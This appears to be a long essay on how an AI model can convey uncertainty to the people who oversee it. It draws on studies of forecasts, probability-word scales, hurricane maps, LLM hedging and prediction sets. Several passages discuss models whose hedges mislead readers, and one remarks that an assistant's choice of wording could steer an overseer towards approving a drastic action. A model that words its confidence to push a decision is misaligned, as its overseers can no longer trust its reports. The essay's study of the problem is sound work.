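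Even people with no more than a high-school diploma did better with a percentage, as their average loss fell from $1,115 with the temperature alone to $1,034. A bare recommendation helped them at least as much, lowering the loss to $1,019, though this group had only 59 members. In *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017) likewise found that forecasts giving a range of values with a stated probability help people regardless of education.

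Money may also have made a difference. In Grounds's first experiment, everyone got the same small fee however they played, and the numbers did not improve their decisions. In the two later experiments, people earned more by playing well, and the numbers helped. Other things changed between the experiments, so this is only suggestive. An owner cares what happens to their own files, whereas an employee who approves an assistant's plans all day may have as little reason to study a percentage as the players on a flat fee.

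### A percentage of what?

A number is precise only if the reader knows what it counts. In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), Joslyn explains that a 20% chance of rain tomorrow means that it rains on 20% of days with the same atmospheric conditions. Those days are the *reference class*, the set of cases the percentage is calculated over, but many people have a different set in mind.

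Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what such a forecast meant. They could choose rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, rain for 30% of the time, or rain in 30% of the region. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose days. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens only a fifth to a third did, and time was the most common choice. One person in Milan said that "a percentage of days is most absurd". Several people in New York and Berlin thought the forecast meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. Official explanations didn't always help. On its website, the Dutch weather service explained 30–70% both as "possible" and as "in some places".

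These misreadings can be harmless. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked at what chance of rain people would take an umbrella, and the average was 56% for those who chose days, 54% for time and 51% for region. In the salting game, students did about as well with "20%" as with "20 out of 100 days like this", which states the reference class. But the salting forecast specified the event exactly, as a temperature of 32°F or less, and the students found out every night whether it had happened.

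The confusion did more damage in an example from medicine. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. Many were alarmed because they thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. They seemed more at ease once the psychiatrist said three to five of every ten patients had such problems. The psychiatrist had used the percentage for some time without checking how patients understood it, and no one had noticed the misunderstanding.

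"I'm 70% sure you want these files archived" has the same defect. It might mean that 70% of requests worded like this one are requests to archive, that 70% of people like this owner want their files archived, or that the assistant is right 70% of the time when it states this level of confidence. These numbers can differ widely. Suppose people want archiving in 70% of such requests but in only 50% of those from small design studios like this owner's, and the assistant's past guesses at "70%" were right 85% of the time. An owner who takes the figure as the assistant's record will trust the guess too little, while one who takes it as the rate for design studios will overestimate how often their peers want archiving.

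People can misread a percentage in ways that remove the uncertainty. Someone who thinks a 30% chance of rain means it will rain for 30% of the day believes that rain is certain. Similarly, an owner could read "70% archive" as a plan to archive 70% of the files, or as a remark that the owner wants archiving fairly strongly. Juanchich and Sirota (2016), in *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, suspect that the percentage format contributes to such errors because it has more than one meaning.

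Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend stating the reference class and what the number does not refer to. An assistant with a long record could write, "The last 50 times I was this sure what you meant, I was right 35 times." The user can compare that with their own memory and use it to decide how closely to check. With a new user, the assistant has no such record and should say that its figure comes from other people's requests. Naming the class makes clear what the figure means, but the figure may still be badly estimated.

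### When a range looks like a plan

Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, call a related mistake the *deterministic construal error*. The reader doesn't realise that a display is about uncertainty and takes it for a plain statement of what will happen. They describe the error in pictures, but readers can misread a range of numbers the same way. Joslyn points out that a forecast high of 53°F might stand for anything from 49 to 56. Someone who sees "49 to 56" could easily take 49 for the night's low and 56 for the day's high.

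An assistant can also be misread when it is unsure what its owner means by "old". Suppose it writes "old projects: 6 to 18 months", meaning that the owner's cut-off is probably somewhere in that range. The owner may read this as a plan to archive projects that ended between 6 and 18 months ago. They might approve it, or object that a three-year-old project should go too, without realizing that the assistant was asking where to draw the line.

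Someone puzzled by a technical term knows to ask about it, but the owner in this example has a complete and sensible interpretation, so nothing prompts them to ask. The assistant should therefore state its doubt in the sentence itself: "I don't know how old a project has to be before you'd call it old. My best guess is a year, but it could be anything from 6 to 18 months."

### Scores beside an AI's answers

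Many AI systems attach a confidence score to an answer, often only to the top one. An online experiment with an image-recognition model gives some reason to show the alternatives too. Its abstract is in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, beside the record for *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*. People described images with the help of one or several suggestions from the model, and some also saw a bar showing its confidence from 0 to 100%. The suggestions made people more accurate. Several ranked suggestions also made them more confident and made the task feel easier, with or without the bar. Greater confidence isn't always good in an overseer, however, and the abstract reports no gain in accuracy from the bar itself.

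A score for only the top answer can also leave out what the overseer needs for a decision. Suppose an office manager knows only that there is a 60% chance the owner wants the files archived. If the remaining 40% is the chance that the owner wants the drafts deleted, archiving loses 0.40 × 10 = 4 minutes on average. If it is the chance that the owner wants everything deleted, archiving loses 0.40 × 15 = 6 minutes. A manager who needs five minutes to reach the owner can't tell whether to call. If the manager also knows that the chances are 30% for deleting the drafts and 10% for deleting everything, the expected loss is 0.30 × 10 + 0.10 × 15 = 4.5 minutes. That is less than the time needed to reach the owner, so the manager should let the assistant archive.

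### The project files in numbers

If the assistant has never worked for this owner and is relying on what ten other people wanted, it could write, "Of ten people who gave me an instruction like this, six wanted the files archived, three wanted only the drafts deleted, and one wanted everything deleted. I don't yet know what you usually do." The owner can then see how much weight the assistant gives each interpretation, which group it is generalizing from, and how little evidence it has.

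The owner can use a stated number without doing any arithmetic. They know what they want, so they only need to notice that the assistant is unsure. An owner who wants only the drafts deleted sees that the assistant has considered this but thinks archiving is twice as likely, and can correct it in a few words. An office manager who doesn't know the owner's wishes has more use for the figures, and can weigh them against the trouble of a call.

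Neither of them can see from the numbers that the words "clear out" caused the doubt. They also can't tell whether the assistant overlooked a possibility, because the three shares add up to 100% either way. And they have to trust that the assistant's estimates are accurate.

Numbers are most dangerous when the assistant is nearly sure of something drastic. If it reports a 90% chance that the owner wants everything deleted, a busy manager may well approve. But if rebuilding the files would take a day, a three-minute question is the better choice unless the chance of a mistake is below 0.6%. The students in the salting game set their cut-off at nearly twice the right level, while a manager who tolerated a 10% risk here would be setting it more than sixteen times too high. The assistant should therefore add what it recommends and why: "There's a 10% chance that this would destroy files the owner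 wants, and rebuilding them would take a day. I recommend asking first." In two of Grounds's experiments, people who saw a recommendation beside the percentage were less likely to skip salting on nights when the risk was low but salting was still worth the expense.

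## The case for words with fixed meanings

The assistant could leave out the percentages and write, "You probably want these files archived." Most people would put it that way. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, the psychologist David Budescu (2016) explains that speakers find words more natural and worry that an exact figure implies a precision they don't have. Mandel and Irwin (2021) add in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* that a phrase takes less work than an estimate and may be harder to prove wrong later. They cite a count of National Weather Service tweets in which 99.9% of the probability forecasts used words. The people who receive forecasts, however, tend to prefer numbers.

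An assistant that is new to an owner has a fair reason to avoid saying "60%", because its guess may be based on ten strangers. But if it uses a word instead, two people can attach very different numbers to that word without noticing, which Budescu calls "an illusion of communication". One office manager may take "probably" to mean 55% and another 90%, and both will think they have understood the assistant. Some organisations try to prevent this by choosing a short list of *verbal probability terms* (words or phrases for a likelihood, such as "likely" or "unlikely") and giving each a numerical range in a table.

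### Two official scales

The best-known table belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. American intelligence agencies have their own in Intelligence Community Directive 203.

| Climate panel's term | Chance | US intelligence term | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | over 99% | Almost certainly | 95–99% |
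| Very likely | over 90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | over 66% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | under 1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The climate panel used words because some of the events it describes are hard to define and its scientists often disagree about the probability (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009, *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*). A word that covers a wide range of probabilities lets them agree on the same sentence.

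The panel's ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", while the American ranges don't overlap. The assistant's 60% belief that the owner wants the project files archived is "likely" on the American scale but only "about as likely as not" on the panel's. NATO's intelligence scale, which Mandel and Irwin reproduce, has five terms and puts "likely" at 60–90%. A table fixes a word's meaning only for readers who know which table the writer is using, and the owner of the files has no reason to know any of them.

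### What readers take the words to mean

Budescu and colleagues tested the panel's words on 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report, such as one stating that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant. One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the panel's table at any time. The other two saw a numerical range beside each word, either the panel's own or a narrower one. The table below combines the first two groups into one and the last two into another.

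| Term | What the panel means | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a printed range, people read the strong terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Access to the table helped only slightly. Printing the range in the sentence cut the share of best estimates outside the panel's range from 53% to 41%.

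Double negatives may have made the results for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" look worse than they should. The researchers needed more sentences with "unlikely", so they rewrote four, and three of those contain a double negative, such as the claim that it is "unlikely" that future typhoons "will not become more intense". Some volunteers may have misread these sentences, which could help explain why the two terms had the same median.

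Budescu and other colleagues then ran a larger survey in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses, and published it in 2014. One group saw the panel's sentences and its table, and the other saw the sentences with the range in brackets after each term. Budescu reports that people in every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel meant. The brackets raised the share of correct readings from 27% to 40%, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma in a report for the news site SciDev.Net. The brackets also made readings more alike across languages.

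Most answers were still wrong even when people could see the correct range. Budescu told Verma and colleagues that people may have let their own opinions about the climate influence their answers. The panel's ranges also don't match ordinary speech well. Researchers redrew them to fit how Americans said they used the words, then applied the new ranges to the British and Australian answers. The share of correct readings rose from 26% to about 40%. An AI company that wants its assistant to use "probably" in a fixed sense should therefore start from what its users already mean by it.

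Some of the panel's authors saw no need for a change. One told Verma and colleagues that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing phrases, since none had raised a serious objection. But people who misread "very likely" as 70% don't know they have misread it, so they have no reason to object.

### Where to put the numbers

The American scale has no overlapping ranges, and readers do better with it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports and varied where the numerical range appeared. They took each reader's lowest and highest plausible values for a phrase and measured how much that range overlapped with the official one. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two share 10 percentage points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

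| Where the range appeared | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up did little, mainly because most people didn't use them. Fewer than half opened the table, and those who did typically opened it for two of the eight sentences. About as many said they used the pop-up, although the instructions pointed it out. An AI company therefore can't expect users to learn what "probably" means from a help page.

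If the sentence has to include the range anyway, the word may be unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin tested this with 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States, who read one forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. Among those who had seen NATO's full table, 40% of best estimates fell inside the right range when the forecast used only a word. The figure was 69% when the forecast gave the range, with or without the word.

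People who saw only a word often gave up on estimating a number. About 23% answered exactly 50%, compared with 5.5% of those who saw both a word and a range and 2.6% of those who saw only the range. The forecast's mention of "half" the civilians may have suggested that answer, but all three versions included it. About one in nine of those who saw only a word put the chance at roughly 50% and gave almost no margin on either side. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people have trouble connecting probability words with numbers, though they did not score lower on a numeracy test. An overseer like this may understand that "probably" signals some doubt but not know how much.

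The word may still be useful as a label, because readers are less likely to mistake "likely (60–90% chance)" for a share of the files than a bare "60–90%". It also makes numbers easier for writers to accept. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that spent eight years adding figures to its phrases, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first because they thought the figures would look like scientific measurements, but they got used to the figures, and the unit paid more attention to its judgments of probability.

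### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Two phrases can stand for the same probability and still lead people to different decisions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the owner still needs the project files. "It's unlikely that you still need them" brings to mind reasons the owner doesn't need them, such as the project being over. "There's a small chance that you still need them" brings to mind reasons the owner might, such as the possibility that the client comes back. Psychologists call this property of a phrase its *directionality*.

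The choice of phrase can have a large effect. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people read that there was "some possibility" a medical treatment would work, and others read that its effect was "quite uncertain". Almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment after reading the first phrase, although a separate group had given both phrases the same numerical probabilities.

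Psychologists have also tested the climate panel's negative terms in a game about landslides. Fifty-five people each made 48 decisions about whether to evacuate an area. Half of the forecasts used the panel's terms, such as "unlikely", and half used positive phrases for the same probabilities. A correct evacuation earned 20 points, a needless one lost 5, and staying put during a landslide lost 50. Under this scoring, evacuating is the better choice whenever the chance of a landslide is above 1 in 15, or about 7%.

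With positive phrases, the players failed to evacuate before a landslide in 6% of their decisions, compared with 11% with negative ones. But they evacuated needlessly in 31% of decisions, compared with 17%. They made more mistakes in total with the positive phrases but scored more points, because failing to evacuate before a landslide lost more points than evacuating needlessly. With a heavier penalty for needless evacuations, the negative phrases might have led to higher scores.

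Neither kind of phrase is neutral, so an assistant's choice between them amounts to a recommendation. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the owner wants everything deleted. "It's unlikely that you still need any of these" encourages the owner to approve the deletion. "There's a small chance that you still need some of these" encourages a second look, which is worthwhile if a wrong deletion would take more than eight hours to repair. But if the assistant used positive phrases for every remote possibility, the owner would waste a lot of time on second looks.

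The official tables don't deal with this. On both scales, most of the terms for low probabilities are forms of "unlikely", so a writer who follows either scale turns the reader's attention away from rare outcomes, including dangerous ones. An assistant that chooses its phrases freely could steer an overseer towards approval without misstating a probability.

### What a model's hedges do to readers

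Chatbots already use *hedges*, phrases that signal doubt, though usually without a table that defines them. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested two kinds of hedge in an experiment where 404 people answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. Some of these people saw answers with first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but…", and others saw answers with general hedges, such as "It's not clear, but…".

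People who saw the first-person hedges had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often than people who saw no hedges. They also gave more correct answers, apparently because they accepted fewer, though still some, of the system's wrong answers. The general hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, but none were statistically significant. Kim and colleagues hedged both right and wrong answers, so the result shows how people react to doubt, whether or not it is justified.

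The difference may arise because "I'm not sure" can only refer to the system, while "It's not clear" may sound like a remark about the state of medicine. This would matter for the project files too, where "It's not clear what you want" could sound like a complaint about the owner's instruction or a suggestion that the owner hasn't decided.

Readers can respond very differently to hedges that sound alike. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after each of several dozen introductory phrases. They relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4% of the time, compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". But the figure was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", though most people would call those two phrases synonyms. All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests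 that each phrase had only about 25 ratings, so small differences mean little. Still, people relied on the "I'm not sure" answer so rarely that an assistant that uses those words when it is 60% confident may convey far more doubt than it has.

When a model doesn't hedge, readers tend to trust it too much. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's confidence in its answers, taken from the probability it gave to each answer, with the confidence of people who read the model's explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The paper calls the difference in calibration between the two the calibration gap, and the difference in discrimination the discrimination gap.

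The experiments involved 301 people and three models that are now old: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. People who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. An assistant that follows "you probably want these archived" with three paragraphs on the merits of archiving may therefore make the user more confident than "probably" was meant to.

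Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that opened with low, medium or high confidence. Both gaps narrowed when the opening matched the model's internal probability. Those probabilities were a useful guide to the model's accuracy, and suitable wording gave readers some of that information.

### Whether a model's words match its confidence

In that experiment, the researchers matched the phrases to the model's confidence. Models do this less well when they choose their own words. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, applied a lenient standard that let each model give words its own meanings. If a model says "perhaps" whenever it is 90% confident, people will misread it at first, but they could learn what it means as long as the meaning stays the same.

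One study estimated how much confidence words such as "perhaps" convey in the answers of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to questions from 11 collections. It estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by having the model answer the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. It defined each model's meaning of "perhaps" as the average confidence across all of that model's sentences containing the word.

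These meanings held up fairly well within one kind of question. For GPT-5, a phrase's average was off by 11 points on new questions from the same collection and by 26 points on a different collection. A user who had learned what the assistant means by "probably" in questions about filing might be badly wrong about what it means in questions about travel.

The phrases were also close in meaning. Most models ranked them in a similar order from one collection to the next, but much of that agreement came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With models like these, a reader can learn something from whether a sentence is hedged, but little from whether the hedge is "probably" or "perhaps". A seven-term scale would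 imply distinctions that the models don't reliably make.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a score for how closely a model's wording follows its confidence, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier findings, including one that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which is a particular problem for oversight. It also mentions a training method that makes models' hedges match their confidence more closely.

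A developer could avoid part of the problem by having ordinary software, rather than the model, choose the words. The system would estimate a probability, and the software would look up the matching phrase in a table like the climate panel's. "Likely" would then always stand for the same range of estimates. The estimates could still be wrong, and readers would still need to see the range.

### The project files in words

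Suppose the assistant is 60% sure and writes, "You probably want these files archived." The nearest word in the experiments is "likely", which people in the study by Wintle and colleagues put at 75% on average when it stood alone. The owner can just agree or object, but the difference matters to an office manager who would need three minutes to phone the owner. If the other two possibilities keep their proportions, the call is worth making whenever the chance that the owner wants archiving is below about 73%. A manager who takes "probably" to mean 75% expects archiving to lose 2.8 minutes on average and skips the call. At the assistant's actual figure of 60%, archiving loses 4.5 minutes on average, so the manager should have phoned.

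"You may not want these files archived" is just as accurate, since there is a 40% chance that the owner wants something else. But the negative wording draws attention to reasons against archiving, and in everyday English "you may not want to" is also a polite warning. An owner who wanted the files archived could take the sentence as advice against it and change a good plan. None of these experiments tested that phrase, so this is a guess, but the assistant can avoid the risk by writing "I'm not sure whether you want these files archived."

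With a word and a range from the American scale, the message would be, "You likely (55–80% chance) want these files archived." If the results of Wintle and colleagues carry over, about four in five readers would choose a figure in that range. That doesn't help the manager much, because the 73% cut-off is in the range too. "Likely (55–65% chance)" would put the whole range below the cut-off, and Budescu and colleagues found that people give narrower estimates when they see a narrower range. The assistant should use the narrower range only if it knows the owner well enough to be that precise. Either way, the assistant needs a second sentence for the possibility that the first one leaves out, and a positive phrase is safer there, such as "There's also a small chance (about 10%) that you want everything deleted."

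## The case for a picture or a set of examples

The assistant could show the owner how the project files would look if it archived them, deleted the drafts, or deleted everything, with one picture for each. With only a percentage or a phrase, the owner has to imagine what the assistant might do. Someone who has trouble with "30%" or "probably" can still see in a picture that a contract is missing.

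Forecasters have two main ways of drawing uncertainty. One is to draw a boundary around the likelier outcomes, such as the *cone of uncertainty* on a hurricane map, a widening band that the storm's centre will probably stay within. The other is an *ensemble display*, which shows many possible outcomes taken from the forecast, such as a few dozen separate storm tracks. An assistant could show its guesses about what someone wants in either way, and research on hurricane maps gives some idea of what could go wrong.

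### How forecasters draw the cone

The US National Hurricane Center introduced the cone in 2002. Its forecasters mark where they expect the storm's centre to be at eight times over the next five days, draw a circle around each point, and enclose the area the circles sweep out. According to the agency's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* (2026), each circle is just large enough to hold two-thirds of the forecast errors from the previous five years. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the radius is 25 nautical miles (46 km) for a forecast 12 hours ahead and 200 nautical miles (370 km) for one five days ahead.

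The circles are sized so that the storm's centre will be outside any given circle about a third of the time. The cone also doesn't show the storm's size, and dangerous winds and floods can reach far beyond the cone's edge. The circles are the same size for every Atlantic storm in a season, even though some storms are harder to predict than others.

Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida in 2022, was very hard to predict. Two to four days before landfall, the American and Canadian computer models predicted that it would go north towards the Florida Panhandle, while the European and British ones predicted that it would turn east towards the middle of the state's Gulf coast (Henson, 2022, *Building a better hurricane 'cone of uncertainty'*). A cone can't show this split, because it suggests that the storm is most likely to follow the middle and that the risk falls evenly on both sides. Forecasters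 have discussed a cone whose width would depend on how much the models disagree, but they worried that its size would change wildly from one forecast to the next.

The National Hurricane Center changed the map in 2026. Its *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season* (2026) explains that the map now shows warnings inland as well as on the coast, and that the cone has a single shade for all five days. Better forecasts have also made most of the Atlantic circles 4–8% smaller.

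The National Hurricane Center is running a second, experimental cone alongside its official one. Its *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* (2026) describes a cone made from ellipses, which treat errors in the storm's speed separately from errors in its direction. The agency expects the storm's centre to be inside each ellipse 90% of the time. Henson (2026), in *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season*, points out that simply enlarging the old circles would put more people inside a cone year after year with nothing much happening to them. By the fourth or fifth day most of the error is in the timing, so the new cone gets longer without getting much wider.

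### What people see in the cone

*Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) describes Hurricane Charley's approach to Florida's west coast in August 2004. The thin black line down the middle of the forecast cone ran over Tampa Bay for more than a day. Less than two hours before landfall, forecasters moved the line about 100 miles south. Charley hit Punta Gorda, about 70 miles south of Tampa, with winds of 145 mph. The area around Punta Gorda had been inside the cone for four days.

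A government survey later questioned people living in zones at risk from even the weakest hurricanes. Around Tampa Bay, 53% of them had evacuated, compared with 31% on the stretch of coast that Charley actually hit. About half of those who stayed on that stretch said they would have left if the storm had seemed to be heading straight for them. Broad and colleagues don't claim that the map caused the difference, since official orders, transport and pets also affect whether people leave.

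When the National Weather Service asked for comments on three designs, 540 of the 962 people who replied preferred the original with its line, and only 121 wanted to keep the dots and drop the line. One person wrote that they had "mentally connected the dots" anyway. The respondents were self-selected, and many were used to the old map, so their votes are weak evidence of which design the public reads best.

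*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty”* (Evans, Broad and colleagues, 2021) asked 2,847 Floridians true-or-false questions about the map. All the statements in this table are false.

| Statement | Share who thought it was true |
|---|---|
| The dotted part of the cone shows the storm at its largest | 58% |
| The cone shows all possible paths of the storm's centre | 48% |
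| Areas outside the cone are not predicted to be damaged | 48% |
| The map shows the forecast size of the storm | 44% |
| The map shows where damage will occur | 40% |

The dotted part covered days four and five, and the single shade introduced in 2026 replaces it. The other errors don't depend on the dots.

Someone who guesses at a true-or-false question will be wrong about half the time, so figures near 50% may partly reflect guessing. Only 18% of people answered all four questions about the cone itself correctly, but guessing would have produced about 6%. Some may also have misread the questions or clicked carelessly, which may be why more people said they would be "most worried" by the letter D, for a tropical depression, than by M, for a major hurricane. The survey is therefore good evidence that people often don't understand the map, but weaker evidence that the map gives them a particular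 wrong idea. To show that it does, researchers have to compare the cone with another display of the same storm.

### Showing the tracks instead

*Understanding the Cone of Uncertainty*, by Ruginski and colleagues, compared three versions of the hurricane forecast cone with a single track and with an ensemble of possible tracks. Participants judged how much damage a storm would do at various places. With any of the cones, they expected more damage in the middle of the storm's path at a later time than at an earlier one, but with the ensemble they expected less. People apparently thought the widening cone meant that the storm was growing, an example of what Joslyn and Savelli call the deterministic construal error.

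Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr then tested this explanation in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (2017). They showed 179 students a cone or an ensemble with an oil rig marked on the map, and asked them to assume that the hurricane would hit the rig. Some students then picked the storm's size on arrival from a row of nine circles, and others picked its wind speed from a row of nine gauges. Neither display gave a reason to expect the storm's size or wind speed to change.

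For a rig at the middle of the path, students with the cone chose a circle about two-thirds of a step larger than students with the ensemble, and a wind speed almost a full step higher. Afterwards, 70% of those who had seen the cone wrongly said that the display showed the hurricane getting larger, compared with 39% of those who had seen the ensemble. Many students missed the main point even with the ensemble, as only 53% said that the forecasters were less certain about later positions, compared with 39% with the cone.

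Showing separate tracks caused a different error, in which viewers favored a rig because a track happened to cross it. In a second experiment, 43 students saw an ensemble with two oil rigs about 100 km apart and chose the one that would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig nearer the middle of the forecast, where the tracks were densest. When a track crossed the rig nearer the middle, students chose the farther one in only 12 of 688 decisions. When a track crossed the farther rig, they chose it in 304 of 688. This effect remained in a third experiment that allowed the answer "equal damage".

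The drawn tracks are only a sample of the paths the storm could take. Another sample from the same forecast would have crossed different points, so whether a line touches a particular rig is mostly luck. Students treated a line touching a rig as information about that rig.

A less drastic remedy is to keep the cone and soften its edge. In *Exploring the Impact of Visualization Design on Non-Expert Interpretation of Hurricane Forecast*, Millet, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) tested one version with a blurred boundary and another with three shades of grey, the darkest nearest the middle. Both came with instructions for reading the cone. Forty-three students spread 100 points over eight compass directions to show where they thought each storm would go, and the researchers compared their answers with those of three experienced meteorologists. Neither version brought the students' answers closer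 to the meteorologists'. The experiment was small, but it gives no reason to think that blurring the edge stops people from treating it as a boundary.

### Moving dots and stacked dots

Another way to keep people from fixating on a line is to draw no lasting lines. In *Dynamic Ensembles versus Cones of Uncertainty*, Witt, Clegg and colleagues showed 18 small squares that shot across a map along possible storm paths and then vanished. Forty students decided whether to evacuate a town after seeing either the squares or a cone.

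As the researchers hoped, the squares made the edge of the cone matter less. Students who saw the cone evacuated far fewer of the towns just outside its edge than of those just inside, although the instructions had told them that a third of the predicted paths lay outside. Evacuations fell off much more gradually among students who saw the squares, which had no visible edge. The drop was about 18 percentage points steeper with the cone.

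But students who saw the squares also evacuated fewer towns near the middle of the forecast, 72% compared with 94% for the cone. The gap was widest when the paths were most spread out, which makes some sense because a wider spread means a smaller chance that the storm will hit any one town. Witt and colleagues call the lower rate potentially undesirable, but the experiment can't show which rate was better. The instructions said that a needless evacuation and a missed one would both be expensive, but not how expensive. In the salting game, by contrast, the price of salt and the penalty for frost determined the right answer.

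People who have experienced a hurricane still seem to rely on the edge of a forecast cone. Witt, Clegg and colleagues compared 22 students in Colorado with 20 in Pensacola, Florida, in *The Impact of Familiarity on Visualizations of Spatial Uncertainty*. Hurricane Sally had flooded Pensacola about six months earlier, after forecasts that put the city first inside the cone, then just outside it, then inside again. When shown a cone, the Florida students chose to evacuate 78% of the towns inside it and not to evacuate 79% of those outside, and their decisions switched at the edge whether the cone was narrow or wide. When shown moving dots, both groups changed their decisions gradually. The motion may not be essential, because still tracks led to similar decisions in another experiment by members of the same group.

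A *quantile dotplot* is an ensemble for a single quantity, such as the time a bus will arrive. To make one with 20 dots, a designer divides the forecast into 20 equally likely slices and stacks one dot for each slice along a time axis. If three dots lie before 8:10, someone who reaches the stop at 8:10 has a 15% chance of having missed the bus. Readers can work out such chances by counting dots, and the designer spaces the dots to match the forecast instead of drawing them at random.

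Fernandes and colleagues tested these plots in 2018 in an experiment in which people made 40 decisions about when to leave for a bus. They compared the dots with written probabilities, several kinds of curve, and a bare average arrival time. Their title gives the main result: *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. (A CDF is a curve showing the chance that the bus has come by each moment.)

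Wu and colleagues point out that every forecast in the experiment had a different average, so an ideal player could have worked out the whole forecast from the average alone. The dots gave such a player no extra information, so their advantage over the bare average must have come from being easier to use. The written probabilities, however, contained less information than the pictures, so the comparison between those two does not test format alone.

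### A list with an edge

An assistant can show the range of things a person might want, much as a forecast map shows the range of paths a storm might take. A *prediction set* is a list of options built to contain the right one with a stated frequency. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) uses these lists for robots that plan with a language model. If someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, the list may contain both. The robot acts if the list has only one option and otherwise asks a person.

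The method behind the stated frequency is called *conformal prediction*. Suppose the assistant has 19 past requests for which it later learned what the person wanted. For each one, a developer looks up the probability that the assistant had given to the right reading, then sorts the 19 probabilities from lowest to highest. If the lowest is 0.05 and the next is 0.25, the assistant from then on lists every reading to which it gives a probability of at least 0.25.

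If a new request is of the same kind as the old ones, the probability the assistant gives to its right reading is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It falls below 0.25 only if it takes one of the bottom two places, so the list omits the right reading in 2 cases out of 20, or 10%. In general, with n past requests and an acceptable miss rate of α, the cut-off is the k-th lowest of the probabilities the assistant gave to the right readings of those requests, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. This works even if the assistant's probabilities aren't calibrated, but poor probabilities lower the cut-off and make the lists longer.

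For the project files, the list would include archiving (0.60) and deleting the drafts (0.30) but leave out deleting everything (0.10). One advantage over the hurricane cone is that the list gets longer when the assistant is unsure about the particular request, whereas the cone's circles are the same for every storm.

The 90% is easy to misunderstand, though, because it is an average over requests. If four in five requests are clear and one in five is vague, the list could contain the right reading 99% of the time for the clear ones and 54% of the time for the vague ones, and the average would still be 90%. But the owner is more likely to be looking at a list when the request is vague. The guarantee also no longer applies if new requests differ from the old ones, as they would if the first 19 came from a law firm and the next from a design studio. And if the owner wants something the assistant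 never thought of, such as moving the files to another drive, the list can't cover it unless the developer has added "something else" as an option.

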